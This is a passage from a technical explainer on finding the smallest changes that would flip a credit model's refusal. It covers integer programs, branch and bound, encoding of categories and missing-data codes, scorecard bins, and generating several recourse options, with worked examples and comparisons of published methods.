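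The u variables make it easy to add rules. If an applicant can realistically work on only one of several features, the modeller requires the sum of (1 − u_j) over those features to be at most 1. Similar conditions keep the yes-or-no columns that encode a category consistent with one another.

### The knapsack problem underneath

In this form, the task is a version of the multiple-choice knapsack problem, which is to pack one item from each of several groups to maximize the total value without exceeding a weight limit. Here, the groups are the applicant's features and the items are the possible changes to each one. The aim is to make the total size of the chosen changes as small as possible while raising the score by at least the required amount.

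Picking the change with the best rate first, which solves the continuous problem, can fail here. Suppose that the gap is 1.0 and three yes-or-no changes are possible:

| Change | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

A has the best rate but leaves the applicant 0.1 short. Adding C, the smallest change that makes up the difference, brings the total change to 1.5. B alone would have closed the gap with a change of 1.2.

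The invented applicant would have the same problem with a slightly more lenient lender. If the required probability were 0.75 instead of 0.8, the gap would be 0.999. Starting with utilisation, the applicant would cut it by 30 points, fall just short, and also need a $5,000 raise, at a total cost of 1.533. A 20-point cut and a $10,000 raise would add exactly 1.0 to the score and cost 1.467.

The multiple-choice knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Small instances are easy, though, and dynamic programming works well when the gains are multiples of a coarse unit. All the gains in the applicant's table are multiples of 0.1, so closing the gap means gaining at least 13 tenths. Dynamic programming would take the features one at a time and record the smallest change that gains at least one tenth, two tenths and so on up to 13. It slows down when the gains have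 many decimal places. Any rule that links several features also forces the programmer to redesign the procedure, whereas a mixed-integer program needs only one more constraint.

### Branch and bound

Commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi use branch and bound to avoid checking every combination. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, so that a binary variable can take a value such as 0.4, and solves the resulting linear program. This relaxed problem allows every change that the original allows, so its smallest change is never larger than the original's. If the relaxed solution meets the whole-number requirement anyway, it is the answer. Otherwise, the solver splits the problem into two parts that together include every permitted change but exclude the fractional solution, and relaxes each part in turn. Once it has found a solution that meets the whole-number requirement,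 it can discard any part whose relaxed solution is at least as large a change, because that part cannot contain a smaller one. When no parts are left, the best solution found is the smallest change.

With the applicant's actual gap of 1.286, this takes five small linear programs:

| Part of the problem | Cheapest relaxed solution | Cost | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | Utilisation −30, income +$9,657 | 1.844 | Split on income |
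| Income up by $5,000 or less | Utilisation −30, income +$5,000, 0.47 fewer inquiries | 1.999 | Discard once 1.867 is known |
| Income up by $10,000 or more | Utilisation −29.5, income +$10,000 | 1.848 | Split on utilisation |
| Same, with utilisation down by 20 or less | Utilisation −20, income +$17,157 | 1.944 | Discard once 1.867 is known |
| Same, with utilisation down by 30 | Utilisation −30, income +$10,000 | 1.867 | Optimal |

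The smallest change is therefore to cut card utilisation from 80% to 50% and raise income from $40,000 to $50,000, at a total cost of 1.867. This adds 1.3 to the score, which brings the probability of repayment to 0.802. The earlier plan, with the same cut in utilisation and one fewer inquiry, also adds 1.3 but has a total cost of 2.2. The solver has proved, without evaluating most of the other 159 combinations, that none of them flips the decision for less than 1.867 at these costs.

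### How fine a grid, and how long it takes

Putting income on a grid raised the applicant's cost from 1.844 to 1.867, or by about 1%. Ustun and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss for cost functions of the form c‖a‖, a constant times the length of the action. If δ_j is the largest step between neighbouring values in feature j's grid, then

cost on the grid − cost with continuous changes ≤ c √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

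One can start from the best continuous action and round each change to a nearby grid value that does not lower the score. Rounding moves each feature by at most one grid step, so it lengthens the action by at most the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes, a bound that halves if every step is half as large.

The same rounding argument works for the weighted L1 distance, which this result does not cover, and gives a tighter bound. The best continuous solution leaves at most one feature between zero and its limit. If the grid includes zero and the limits, only that feature needs rounding, and the loss is at most the distance added by one step. For the applicant, one step of income adds 0.333 to the distance, so the loss of 0.023 was far below the bound.

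A fine grid requires many binary variables. In one experiment by Ustun and colleagues, on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, the grid for a person's largest recent bill had 3,420 values. The eight changeable features had more than 10,000 values in total, giving up to 49 quadrillion combinations. CPLEX 12.8 took under 0.1 seconds per person to find a proven optimum or prove that no solution existed. At that speed, a lender could process 30,000 refused applicants one after another in under an hour.

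Two refinements help the solver. The program can leave out changes that would lower the score, unless another rule requires them, because they add to the total change without helping to flip the decision. The modeller can also tell the solver that only one variable in each feature's list can be non-zero. The solver then splits the whole list in two, as in the applicant's split between raises of up to $5,000 and raises of at least $10,000, instead of deciding on one value at a time.

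Solvers have also improved. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, cite a 2012 estimate that the effort needed to solve the same mixed-integer problems had fallen by a factor of a hundred billion.

### Limiting the number of changes

A small total change can still involve many features, so a modeller may want to allow at most K of them to change. On the grid, the modeller does this by adding the constraint that the sum of (1 − u_j) over all features is at most K.

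It is harder when features can change continuously, because the program then has no variable that records whether a feature has changed. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, add a binary variable z_j for each feature and require that

|a_j| ≤ M z_j for every feature j, and z₁ + … + z_d ≤ K

M is a constant at least as large as any change the feature might need. If z_j is 0, the feature can't change, and if z_j is 1, the condition has no practical effect. This is called a big-M constraint.

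The weakness shows when the solver relaxes the z's. Suppose the invented applicant may change only one feature, so K = 1. No single change can win approval, because the largest gain from any one feature is 1.2. With M = 1,000 for every feature, however, the relaxed program can cut utilisation by 30 points with a z of 0.03 and raise income by $9,657 with a z of about 0.01. These z's add up to about 0.04, far below the limit of 1. The relaxed cost is therefore still 1.844, the same as with no limit on the number of changes, and the solver has to split the problem further to establish that no single change works.

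If M is instead set to each feature's largest permitted change, a feature that moves halfway to its limit uses half of the allowance. The relaxed program can then add at most 1.2 to the score, so the solver can immediately rule out solutions with only one change. The grid version has this property automatically, because any change reduces u_j, even in the relaxed program.

A huge M also causes numerical problems. Solvers typically treat a value within about 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If M is a million, a solver would treat a z of 0.00001 as zero but still let the feature change by 10 units. Ustun and colleagues give weak relaxations and numerical instability as reasons to prefer the grid. They also note that the continuous version allows only linear cost functions, which rules out percentile costs.

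Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that how closely the relaxation matches the original problem often predicts a program's difficulty better than the number of variables or constraints does. They describe a program with a big-M constraint that fits a regression line while discarding a few outliers. Its relaxation can fit perfectly by discarding a small fraction of every data point, so it gives the solver no useful information, and the program is hard to solve with a few hundred points. The grid program's relaxation is much closer to the original problem. When a single condition links the features and the cost is a sum, the relaxation has an optimal solution in which at most one feature is undecided between two values, however many values the grid contains. This largely explains how a program with 10,000 binary variables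 can take less than a tenth of a second to solve.

### Exact search against other methods

If the program uses the same weights as the lender's system, any action that an exact solver returns will flip the decision, because the program requires it. Actions from other methods have to be tested, and they fail surprisingly often for models this simple.

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, compared 27 methods on common datasets, with up to 50 people per dataset who had received an unfavourable prediction. Their results for the penalty method of Wachter and colleagues were:

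| Dataset | Success, linear model | Success, neural network | Total time, linear model | Total time, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicts high income) | 68% | 44% | 0.8 s | 8.0 s |
| COMPAS (predicts reoffending) | 100% | 74% | 0.9 s | 40.2 s |
| Credit (predicts default) | 100% | 70% | 0.8 s | 37.7 s |

Sixteen other methods found a counterfactual for everyone on the same linear model, so at least some of the failures behind the 68% figure came from the search itself rather than from the lack of a favourable profile.

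When the penalty method succeeded on the linear credit model, its counterfactuals had the shortest average distance from the person's data of all the methods, 0.128. But they changed 7.7 of the 20 encoded features on average. Another method, CoGS, changed only one feature, at a distance of 0.331. The benchmark measures straight-line distance, which favours many small changes over one large one, so a shorter distance doesn't necessarily mean better advice.

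The benchmark does not include the program of Ustun and colleagues. Maragno and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, between their own mixed-integer program and DiCE, a popular tool that generates several different counterfactuals for each person. They used a version of DiCE that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate profiles. Each method had to produce three counterfactuals for each of 30 people, and the model was a logistic regression:

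| | HELOC (home-equity credit) | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that flip the decision, mixed-integer program | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactuals that flip the decision, DiCE | 70% | 92% |
| Features left unchanged, mixed-integer program | 88% | 88% |
| Features left unchanged, DiCE | 21% | 21% |

DiCE's counterfactuals were also more than twice as far from the person's data on HELOC, and about 500 times as far on Give Me Some Credit. The second ratio probably reflects units more than quality, since the distances look as if they come from unscaled data. Part of the extra distance comes from DiCE's deliberate search for variety, but that doesn't excuse the counterfactuals that failed to flip the decision. DiCE's settings seem to affect how often it succeeds, because in tests by Ahmed and colleagues a version of it succeeded for everyone on the linear credit model. That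 version took 285 seconds for at most 50 people, an average of at least 5.7 seconds each.

Speed is little reason to avoid exact search on a linear model. The penalty method took roughly 0.02 seconds per person in the benchmark and the grid program took less than 0.1, though on different computers and different data. Both are fast enough for a web page that responds to a refused application. A better reason to use another method is not having access to the model's weights, which the mixed-integer program needs. Some heuristic methods need only the ability to submit a profile and see the decision, so a consumer group could use them without the lender's cooperation.

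Exact search is also easier to reproduce. Parmentier and Vidal object that heuristic methods can give the same person different explanations depending on where the search starts. The lowest cost is the same whichever solver finds it, because it depends only on the model, the cost function and the action set. If two plans tie for the lowest cost, the lender needs a rule for choosing between them.

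### Trees and neural networks

For a nonlinear model, the cost function, the grid and the rules about permitted changes can stay the same, but constraints describing the whole model must replace the single inequality for the score. For an ensemble of decision trees, Parmentier and Vidal use one binary variable per level of each tree to record whether the altered profile goes left or right. Further constraints ensure that one set of feature values fits the route through every tree. With 100 trees of up to five levels, their program found the optimum in 0.5 to 3 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. With 500 trees, it took up to two minutes. A heuristic designed for trees returned counterfactuals that were 4.8 times as far away as necessary on one credit dataset and 10.2 times on another. However, tree ensembles make arbitrary decisions about profiles unlike any in the training data,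 and an exact search will find such a profile if it is close. On data about credit card defaults, none of the optimal counterfactuals passed a test for resembling ordinary customers with the favourable outcome. Requiring them to pass raised the average cost from 0.03 to 0.56.

Neural networks are harder to handle. In the common type known as a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Justin and colleagues show how four linear inequalities and one binary variable can represent a neuron exactly, provided that the modeller knows upper and lower bounds on its weighted sum. The small network in the benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues would need 96 such variables. The bounds play the same role as M, so loose bounds weaken the relaxation, and the direct approach does not scale to networks of practical size. Approximating a complicated model with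 a linear one near the applicant and solving the linear program instead is less reliable, because the result may not flip the real model's decision and a failed search no longer proves that no change would. The software of Ustun and colleagues can handle random forests only through such an approximation. When Maragno and colleagues applied it to them, 83% of its answers flipped the decision on Give Me Some Credit, and on HELOC it found no counterfactual for any of the 30 people. The mixed-integer program that described the forest directly found one for all 30.

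## How are categories, missing-data codes and scorecard bins encoded?

The invented lender's features are all numbers or yes-or-no answers. Real lenders also ask questions whose answers have no natural order, such as type of housing, and credit files contain codes for missing information. Many lenders also sort every feature into bins before they fit the model. A linear model can use all of this once the lender converts it into columns of numbers. The search for the smallest change needs extra constraints, because many combinations of numbers in those columns can't correspond to any applicant.

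### Categories

One-hot encoding replaces a feature with C categories by C 0-or-1 columns, exactly one of which is 1 for each person. Suppose the invented lender also asks about housing, and its model adds 0 to the score for renters, 0.3 for people who live with their parents and 1.0 for owners. The applicant rents, so the score is still 0.1 and the gap 1.286.

Fitting the model causes no trouble, because every past borrower ticked one box. A search for counterfactuals, however, changes the columns. If only housing could change and the search treated the three columns as unrelated features, it would switch on both "lives with parents" and "owns". This adds 1.3 to the score and wins approval for a person whom the lender's form doesn't allow. One condition prevents it:

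d_rent + d_parents + d_own = 1, where each d is 0 or 1

Housing can now add at most 1.0, and the solver correctly reports that no change in housing alone is enough. (Some lenders drop one of the columns, since the others determine it. The remaining columns must then add up to at most 1.)

Letting the columns take fractions makes the problem easier to solve, but rounding the result to the category with the largest share can give an answer that is much worse than the best one or that fails to flip the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) reports both failures in its experiments, and both can happen to the invented applicant. Suppose that only utilisation and housing can change, and that any change of housing has a cost of 3. The relaxed solution cuts utilisation by 30 points and makes the applicant 38.6% owner and 61.4% renter.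 Rounding to renter raises the score by only 0.9, so the lender refuses again. Rounding to owner wins approval at a cost of 4.2, but buying a home and cutting utilisation by just 10 points would have been enough, at a cost of 3.4.

Exact search is fast enough to use with encoded categories. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's exact method took less than a second per person on census data with around ten categorical features, encoded as almost 100 columns.

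Some categories have an order, such as levels of education. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives each level its own column and requires f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ f₃ ≥ …, so nobody can have a master's degree without the levels below it. Each column's weight is then the gain in score from moving up to that level from the one below.

These conditions guarantee only that the altered profile is a valid way to fill in the form. In one of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's examples, the unconstrained search chose one category per feature but still changed a person's race, and changed their native country from the United States to Peru. The action set must exclude such changes.

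### Codes for missing information

The standard test case comes from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, which released 10,459 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines for a competition on explainable models. Each record has 23 features, and the task is to predict whether the borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years. One feature is the number of months since the most recent delinquency, or late payment. It can take these values:

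| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 or more | Months since the last late payment |
| −7 | Condition not met, for example no late payments |
| −8 | No usable or valid accounts or inquiries |
| −9 | No credit bureau record |

A model that treated the codes as numbers would place −7 in months since the most recent late payment just below 0, next to people who paid late this month. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) compared repayment rates and concluded that −7 most likely means no late payment in the past seven years. In months since the most recent inquiry, the same code most likely means that a lender made an inquiry within the past seven days, a period that feature excludes. So −7 is about the best possible value of the first feature and the worst of the second, and the paper replaced it with 84 months and 0 respectively.

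Many researchers remove the codes. Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, dropped the 5.6% of the data that they counted as missing, which matches the share of records that contain only −9. OpenML's dataset *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) also leaves out those records and marks all the remaining codes as missing, without distinguishing between them.

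This is convenient but can discard useful information. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a scorecard from the same data and flagged the applicants without a valid date for their last inquiry. These applicants made up about 5% of the total, and only 18% of them fell seriously behind on payments, compared with 52% of all applicants.

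The alternative is to keep one column for the number and add a yes-or-no column, or indicator, for each code. *TIP* (2017) does this for the FICO data, using three columns for −7, −8 and the number. A value of −8 becomes 0, 1, 0, and a value of 20 months becomes 0, 0, 20. Russell uses the same idea and builds a set of constraints on it.

### The mixed polytope

The new columns again allow contradictory combinations, such as a last late payment 20 months ago together with the code for no late payments. Russell's constraints exclude these combinations. He calls the region they enclose the "mixed polytope" (a polytope is a shape with flat sides).

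For a single feature, let c be the numeric column and let d₇, d₈ and d₉ be the indicators for the three codes. A further indicator, d_num, is 1 when the value is a number. The numbers run from L to U, F is a default value, and r and s are the rise and the fall from it. The constraints are:

d_num + d₇ + d₈ + d₉ = 1

c = F + r − s

0 ≤ s ≤ (F − L) d_num

0 ≤ r ≤ (U − F) d_num

The first line allows either a number or one code. If the value is a number, the fall is at most F − L, which takes c down to L, and the rise is at most U − F, which takes c up to U. If a code is on, d_num is 0, so both limits are zero and c must stay at F. For an applicant who last paid late 3 months ago, with a range of 0 to 83 months and F = 3, the fall is at most 3 months and the rise at most 80.

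Russell's paper gives the limit on the fall as (L − F) d_num. This must be a slip, because L − F is negative whenever F is above L. No fall could then satisfy the constraint when d_num is 1, so the feature could never take a numeric value. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) restates the formulation with the correct limits.

The feature's contribution to the score is

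w c + v₇ d₇ + v₈ d₈ + v₉ d₉

where w is the weight of one month and the v's are the weights of the codes. As with purely numeric features, the condition on the score needs the value c, while the distance needs r + s. If the model works with standardised numbers, the program divides w by the feature's standard deviation, as Nguyen Thanh and colleagues do, and the advice can stay in months.

Russell chooses F separately for each applicant. If the applicant's value is a number, F is that number, so r and s measure how far the value moves from it, and a switch to a code adds no numeric distance. If the applicant has a code, F is the median, so a switch to a number is measured from a typical value. Switching to a code, or from a code to a number, adds a separate penalty, which is higher for rarer codes.

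Choosing F this way usually shifts the score of everyone with a code by wF, because their numeric column now holds F, whereas it usually held 0 when the lender fitted the model. Russell writes that altering the intercept compensates for this, but a new intercept would also shift the score of everyone whose value is a number. Subtracting wF from the weight of each code corrects only the scores of people with a code. Němeček and colleagues avoid the problem by writing c = F d_num + r − s, which makes c zero whenever a code is on.

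The grid program of Ustun and colleagues could also handle codes by adding each one to the feature's list of permitted changes. But it would need a binary variable for every month in the range, while the mixed polytope needs only four for the whole feature. The mixed polytope also makes simple rules easy to write. For example, the modeller can stop a number from falling by setting s = 0.

Němeček and colleagues used this encoding to explain a small neural network trained on a German credit dataset. Their program found a counterfactual for 99.4% of 500 people, and every counterfactual left fixed features unchanged and changed one-way features only in the allowed direction. DiCE, the heuristic tool in the earlier comparison, flipped the decision for 99.2% of them but met these constraints for only 3.4%.

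### Why the indicators must be whole numbers

Without a condition on the score, the solver could let the indicators take fractions and still get a sensible answer, because a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner of the region, and every corner of the mixed polytope is a real state (the default value, one end of the range, or a code). The condition on the score cuts through the region and creates new corners along its edges. A new corner between 3 months and 83 months is still a valid number of months, but one between 3 months and the code −7 doesn't correspond to any real state.

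Suppose an applicant who last paid late 3 months ago needs 0.9 more on the score. Each further month without a late payment adds 0.02, at a cost of 0.05. Switching to the code −7 adds 1.8 (its weight of 1.86 minus the 0.06 from the 3 months), at a cost of 3. If d_num and d₇ can be fractions, the minimum-cost solution sets both to one half, which adds 0.9 at a cost of 1.5. No real applicant matches this solution, because a person has either paid late or not. If both must be whole numbers, the minimum-cost solution is 45 more months without a late payment, at a cost of 2.25. Switching fully to −7 would also flip the decision, but at the higher cost of 3.

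### The FICO experiment

Russell trained a logistic regression on the FICO data, whose 23 features became 56 columns after encoding. He estimated that the method of Wachter and colleagues would have needed about 4¹¹ runs, or 4 million, so he did not attempt the comparison. The integer program searches all the combinations at once.

One refused applicant received a single short explanation, which said that the model would have approved the application if the external risk estimate, a summary of the applicant's credit risk, had been 72 instead of −9. The code −9 means that the bureau had no record. Russell concludes that the missing estimate was the only thing wrong with the application, so the applicant knows what to fix.

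The code −9, which marks a missing estimate for this feature, had a positive weight, but a typical estimate adds much more to the score. Someone reading the list of weights might therefore wrongly think that a missing estimate helps.

But the conclusion about this applicant may be too strong. According to *Consumer-Driven Explanations*, 588 of the records have −9 in every feature, and the published example lists only the change. If the applicant was one of the 588, every feature was missing, and the estimate was the one that could be filled in with the smallest change.

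Other explanations in the same experiment show that the mixed polytope treats each feature separately. In several, the model would have approved a refused applicant if their card utilisation had been −9 and one or two other values had also changed. Outside the 588 empty records, −9 occurs only in the external risk estimate, so the data contain no records of this kind. The model's score for such a record is also unreliable. The −9 indicators of the 22 features other than the external risk estimate are all 1 in the empty records and all 0 in the rest, so the data can determine only the sum of their weights. The fitting procedure divides that sum among the features in a way that is unrelated to repayment.

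Another explanation suggests six inquiries in the past six months, excluding the last seven days, but leaves the applicant's total for the full six months at one. This profile is impossible because the first count cannot exceed the total.

Simple linear constraints can fix both problems. The modeller can require the −9 indicators of the 22 features to be equal and the external estimate's indicator to be at least as large. The modeller can also require the partial count of inquiries not to exceed the total. The encoding doesn't supply these constraints, so someone has to know the data well enough to write them.

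Yes-or-no features can be encoded the same way. For the law-school data, Russell treated race as a feature whose numeric range contains only 0, with one extra code for 1. This avoided the two separate runs that Wachter and colleagues needed.

### Bins, weight of evidence and points

In a scorecard, a feature's effect depends only on which bin its value falls into. In the process Bücker and colleagues describe, an algorithm first splits each feature where the split best separates good borrowers from bad ones. The analyst then merges very small bins and any that break a required trend. For example, FICO's competition required the predicted risk to move in one direction with the time since the last late payment, so Bücker and colleagues merged two bins in which the default rate went the other way.

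Each bin then gets a number, its weight of evidence (WoE):

WoE = ln( share of all good borrowers who are in the bin / share of all bad borrowers who are in the bin )

A bin's weight of evidence (WoE) is the log of its odds of repayment divided by the odds in the whole sample, so a WoE of zero means average risk. In the FICO data, 52% of borrowers were bad, so the overall odds were 48 to 52, or 0.923. Among borrowers with more than 95.4% of their accounts never paid late, 40% were bad, which gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The WoE of this bin is ln(1.5 / 0.923), or 0.49.

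The logistic regression uses the WoE values instead of the original data and fits one coefficient per feature. Each bin contributes its WoE times the feature's coefficient to the log-odds, and a final rescaling converts this contribution into points. Bücker and colleagues set 500 points to mean odds of 50 to 1, with every 20 points doubling the odds, so one unit of log-odds equals 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9 points. On this scale the invented applicant's gap of 1.286 would be 37 points.

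Their scorecard treats the percentage of accounts never paid late as follows, with the WoE calculated here from their default rates:

| Accounts never paid late | Bad borrowers | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.4% or less | 90% | −2.12 | −24 |
| 58.4% to 83.2% | 75% | −1.02 | −12 |
| 83.2% to 95.4% | 60% | −0.33 | −4 |
| More than 95.4% | 40% | 0.49 | 5 |

The score is linear in the WoE values but rises in steps with the feature. An applicant gains nothing by going from 84% to 95%, but gains 9 points by going from 95% to 96%. A method that follows the slope of the score does not work, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the bin edges, where the score jumps.

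Missing-data codes can have their own bins, so that a single list of bins covers both numbers and codes. Bücker and colleagues instead used a separate flag for a missing inquiry date. The flag is worth 30 points, and a last inquiry more than 10.5 months ago is worth 21. A program that treated the flag and the date as unrelated could produce a contradictory profile that gets both sets of points, with the date marked as missing but also set to more than 10.5 months ago.

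### An integer program for scorecards

Navas-Palencia (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling*, adapted the integer program to this kind of model. Let x_i be the WoE of the applicant's present bin for feature i, and let z_ij be a binary variable that equals 1 if the applicant moves to another bin j. The new WoE is

x′_i = x_i + the sum over j of (WoE_ij − x_i) z_ij

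subject to z_i1 + z_i2 + … ≤ 1 for every feature i

If every z is 0, the feature keeps its current WoE, and if one z is 1, the current WoE cancels out, leaving the new bin's WoE. The second line allows at most one new bin per feature, and a further condition limits how many features may change. This is the grid program with bins instead of individual values.

Navas-Palencia tested the program on a refused applicant from the FICO data, whom a scorecard with 12 features gave a default probability of 0.742. Approval required bringing this down to 0.5. The objective was a weighted sum of the distance from the applicant's data and a second term that favours profiles resembling typical applicants. The results were:

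| Features allowed to change | Recommended changes | New default probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts never paid late: from 83% to at least 97.5% | 0.484 | 0.3 s |
| 2 | Accounts never paid late: to 91.5–95.5%; months since last inquiry: from 0 to 1.5–10.5 | 0.436 | 0.3 s |
| 3 | Accounts never paid late: to 91.5–95.5%; months since last inquiry: to 0.5–1.5; heavily used accounts: from 2 to 1 | 0.478 | 0.4 s |
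| 4 | The same three changes; card utilisation: from 28% to 31.5–37.5% | 0.489 | 0.5 s |

These times are for a free solver on one thread of a 1.7 GHz processor, so speed is no obstacle for scorecards either.

An applicant would do better to ignore the recommendation in the last row, to use more of the card limit. That change raises the default probability from 0.478 to 0.489 and takes the profile further from the applicant's own data. The program includes it only because it makes the profile more typical, which lowers the weighted sum from 7.29 to 7.22.

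The single change in the first row is large in practice. Someone who has paid late on one of six accounts would need 34 more accounts with a perfect record to reach 97.5%, as long as the late one stays on file.

### Distance in risk instead of effort

The distance in this program is the sum of w_i |x′_i − x_i|, where w_i is a scaling weight. Since x_i and x′_i are WoE values, the distance measures how much the default rate differs between the old and new bins. It does not account for how much the applicant must change to reach the new bin.

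In the scorecard of Bücker and colleagues, applicants gain 8 points once the average age of their accounts exceeds 80.4 months. An applicant who opens no new accounts has to wait one month if the average is now 80 months, and 21 months if it is 60. Both averages fall in the same bin, so the WoE distance is 0.49 before scaling in either case.

When Navas-Palencia gave priority to distance over typicality, with two changes allowed, the program recommended raising the average age of the applicant's accounts from 65 months to at least 97.5, instead of waiting a couple of months after the last inquiry. Raising the average age that much takes more than two and a half years. He explains that the relative difference was smaller for the age of the accounts. That is true of the WoE values, but few applicants would consider the longer wait a smaller change.

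The measure is also close to circular. Moving to a better bin adds c_i (x′_i − x_i) to the score and w_i (x′_i − x_i) to the distance, where c_i is the feature's coefficient and w_i is its scaling weight. If the weights were proportional to the coefficients, the distance of any plan made up only of improvements would be its gain in score multiplied by a constant. The "closest" counterfactual would then be the plan that overshoots the cut-off by the least, regardless of how long it takes to carry out.

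This is easy to repair because the modeller can assign any penalty to each move, as in the grid program. For example, the penalty can be the number of months or percentage points from the applicant's actual value to the nearest edge of the new bin, divided by the feature's MAD. The rest of the program stays the same.

### Aiming at a probability

Navas-Palencia also considers requests such as reducing the default probability from 0.6 to 0.4. If the applicant needs a probability of 0.4 or lower, this requirement is an ordinary cut-off: the log-odds of default must be at most ln(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.405.

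The logistic curve matters only when the objective includes the difference between the new probability and a target, because that difference is not linear in the score. Navas-Palencia then replaces the curve with a chain of R straight segments. Segment r covers scores from b_{r−1} to b_r and has slope α_r and intercept β_r. A binary variable q_r selects one segment, and a variable h_r carries the score on it:

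q₁ + … + q_R = 1, and h₁ + … + h_R = score

b_{r−1} q_r ≤ h_r ≤ b_r q_r for every segment r

probability ≈ the sum over r of (α_r h_r + β_r q_r)

For every unused segment, q_r is 0, which forces h_r to 0 as well. For the selected segment, h_r therefore equals the whole score, and the last line computes the probability from that segment's linear approximation. Using more segments makes the approximation more accurate but the program larger.

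An analyst who wants a profile that the model rates at 40% risk could use this version. It suits a refused applicant less well because, with a target of 0.4, it penalizes a default probability of 0.3 more than one of 0.42.

Navas-Palencia also offers the approximation as a way to enforce an upper or lower limit on the probability, where it is unnecessary and can lead to wrong recommendations. The invented lender requires a repayment probability of 0.8. If the segments join the curve at whole-number scores, the straight line between 1 and 2 runs below the curve and reaches 0.8 only at a score of 1.460, while the true cut-off is 1.386. The applicant's best plan, a 30-point cut in utilisation and a $10,000 raise, brings the score to 1.4, so the program would wrongly reject it. It would instead recommend a 20-point cut and a $20,000 raise, with an objective value of 2.133 rather than 1.867. For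 required probabilities below 0.5, the line runs above the curve, so the program could recommend a plan that the lender would refuse.

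## How can the program give one applicant several options, or many applicants one?

The invented applicant's smallest change is to cut card utilisation by 30 points and earn $10,000 more. If their employer has frozen pay, this advice is useless to them, even though other plans would also win approval. Wachter and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a single counterfactual may depend on something the person can't change, while other changes are within their reach, and they recommended offering several different counterfactuals.

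Solving for the next-smallest change doesn't help much. For this applicant, that change is cutting utilisation by 20 points and earning $20,000 more, which is even worse for someone who can't get a raise. The program needs a rule for what makes two options different.

### Forbidding a combination of features

Ustun and colleagues treat two actions as different if they change different sets of features. Their procedure finds the action that minimizes the program's objective, adds a constraint that rules out every action changing exactly the same features, and solves the program again. It repeats this until the list is long enough or no feasible action remains. They call the list a flipset.

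The first solution changes income and utilisation. Since u_j is 1 when feature j stays as it is, the constraint is:

(1 − u_income) + (1 − u_utilisation) + u_inquiries + u_savings ≤ 3

The left side reaches 4 only if income and utilisation both change and the other two features don't. Every other combination gives 3 or less, so the constraint removes one combination and leaves the rest. The first four options are:

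| Option | Changes | Gain in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilisation −30 points, income +$10,000 | 1.3 | 1.867 |
| 2 | Utilisation −30 points, one fewer inquiry | 1.3 | 2.200 |
| 3 | Utilisation −10 points, income +$15,000, one fewer inquiry | 1.3 | 2.400 |
| 4 | Income +$15,000, two fewer inquiries | 1.4 | 3.000 |

Seven more options follow, each of which includes opening a savings account and has a cost of at least 4.10. An applicant whose pay is frozen can choose option 2. But each option works only as a whole. Someone who combined the raise from option 1 with the reduction in inquiries from option 2 would gain only 0.8, and the lender would refuse them again.

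Option 3 changes every feature that appears in options 1 and 2, because the constraint still allows larger combinations that contain an earlier one. This is useful here because option 3 suits someone who can cut utilisation by only 10 points. In other cases the larger combination is almost a copy of the earlier one. In a flipset that Ustun and colleagues computed for a refused credit card customer, one option is to have made a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, and another is to have paid $775 and had one fewer month of low spending. A modeller who wants to exclude such options can require at least one feature from each earlier combination to stay unchanged. For the invented applicant, this would remove option 3 and every other combination of more than two features, leaving the six possible pairs.

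If the procedure runs until no solutions remain, the length of the list measures how much choice the model gives a person. In one experiment, a 28-year-old had four options with a model trained on borrowers of all ages, but only one with a model trained without anyone under 35. The count can mislead, because one of the changes on the longer list was to be 60 to 89 days late with a payment once instead of never. A complete list can also be very long, since four changeable features have 15 possible combinations and ten have 1,023.

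### Forbidding every change already used

Russell uses a stricter rule that forbids, where possible, each individual change used in an earlier explanation. If an explanation changed a number, that number must keep its present value in later explanations, although the feature may still switch to a missing-data code. If an explanation switched a feature to a code, later explanations can't switch it to the same code. The procedure adds these bans one at a time and drops any ban that would leave the program without a solution. It stops when it gets the same explanation twice in a row.

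For the invented applicant, this gives only two options. The first is again to cut utilisation and raise income. With both changes banned, the lowest-cost plan is to have two fewer inquiries and open a savings account, at a cost of 4.965. Banning either of these changes would leave no solution, so the procedure drops both bans, finds the same plan again and stops. The second option helps someone who can change neither income nor utilisation. But the list skips the plan with less utilisation and one fewer inquiry, which has less than half the cost of the second option.

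Requiring varied explanations can also reveal what a model relies on. Russell trained a logistic regression on the law-school data to predict whether students would get above-average first-year grades. It predicted above-average grades for a white student with an exam score of 48 and a grade average of 3.7. The nearest explanation was that an exam score of 32.3 would have changed the prediction. After the rules barred changes to the exam score, the next explanation was that the model would have predicted below-average grades if the student had been black. By these figures, being black lowered the prediction at least as much as losing 15.7 points on the exam. For another white student, a similar explanation about race came third, after one about exam scores and one about grades.

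The procedure gives only one explanation when no others are possible. A student with an exam score of 18.3 got a single explanation, raising the score to 36.4, because no other change could make up for the low score.

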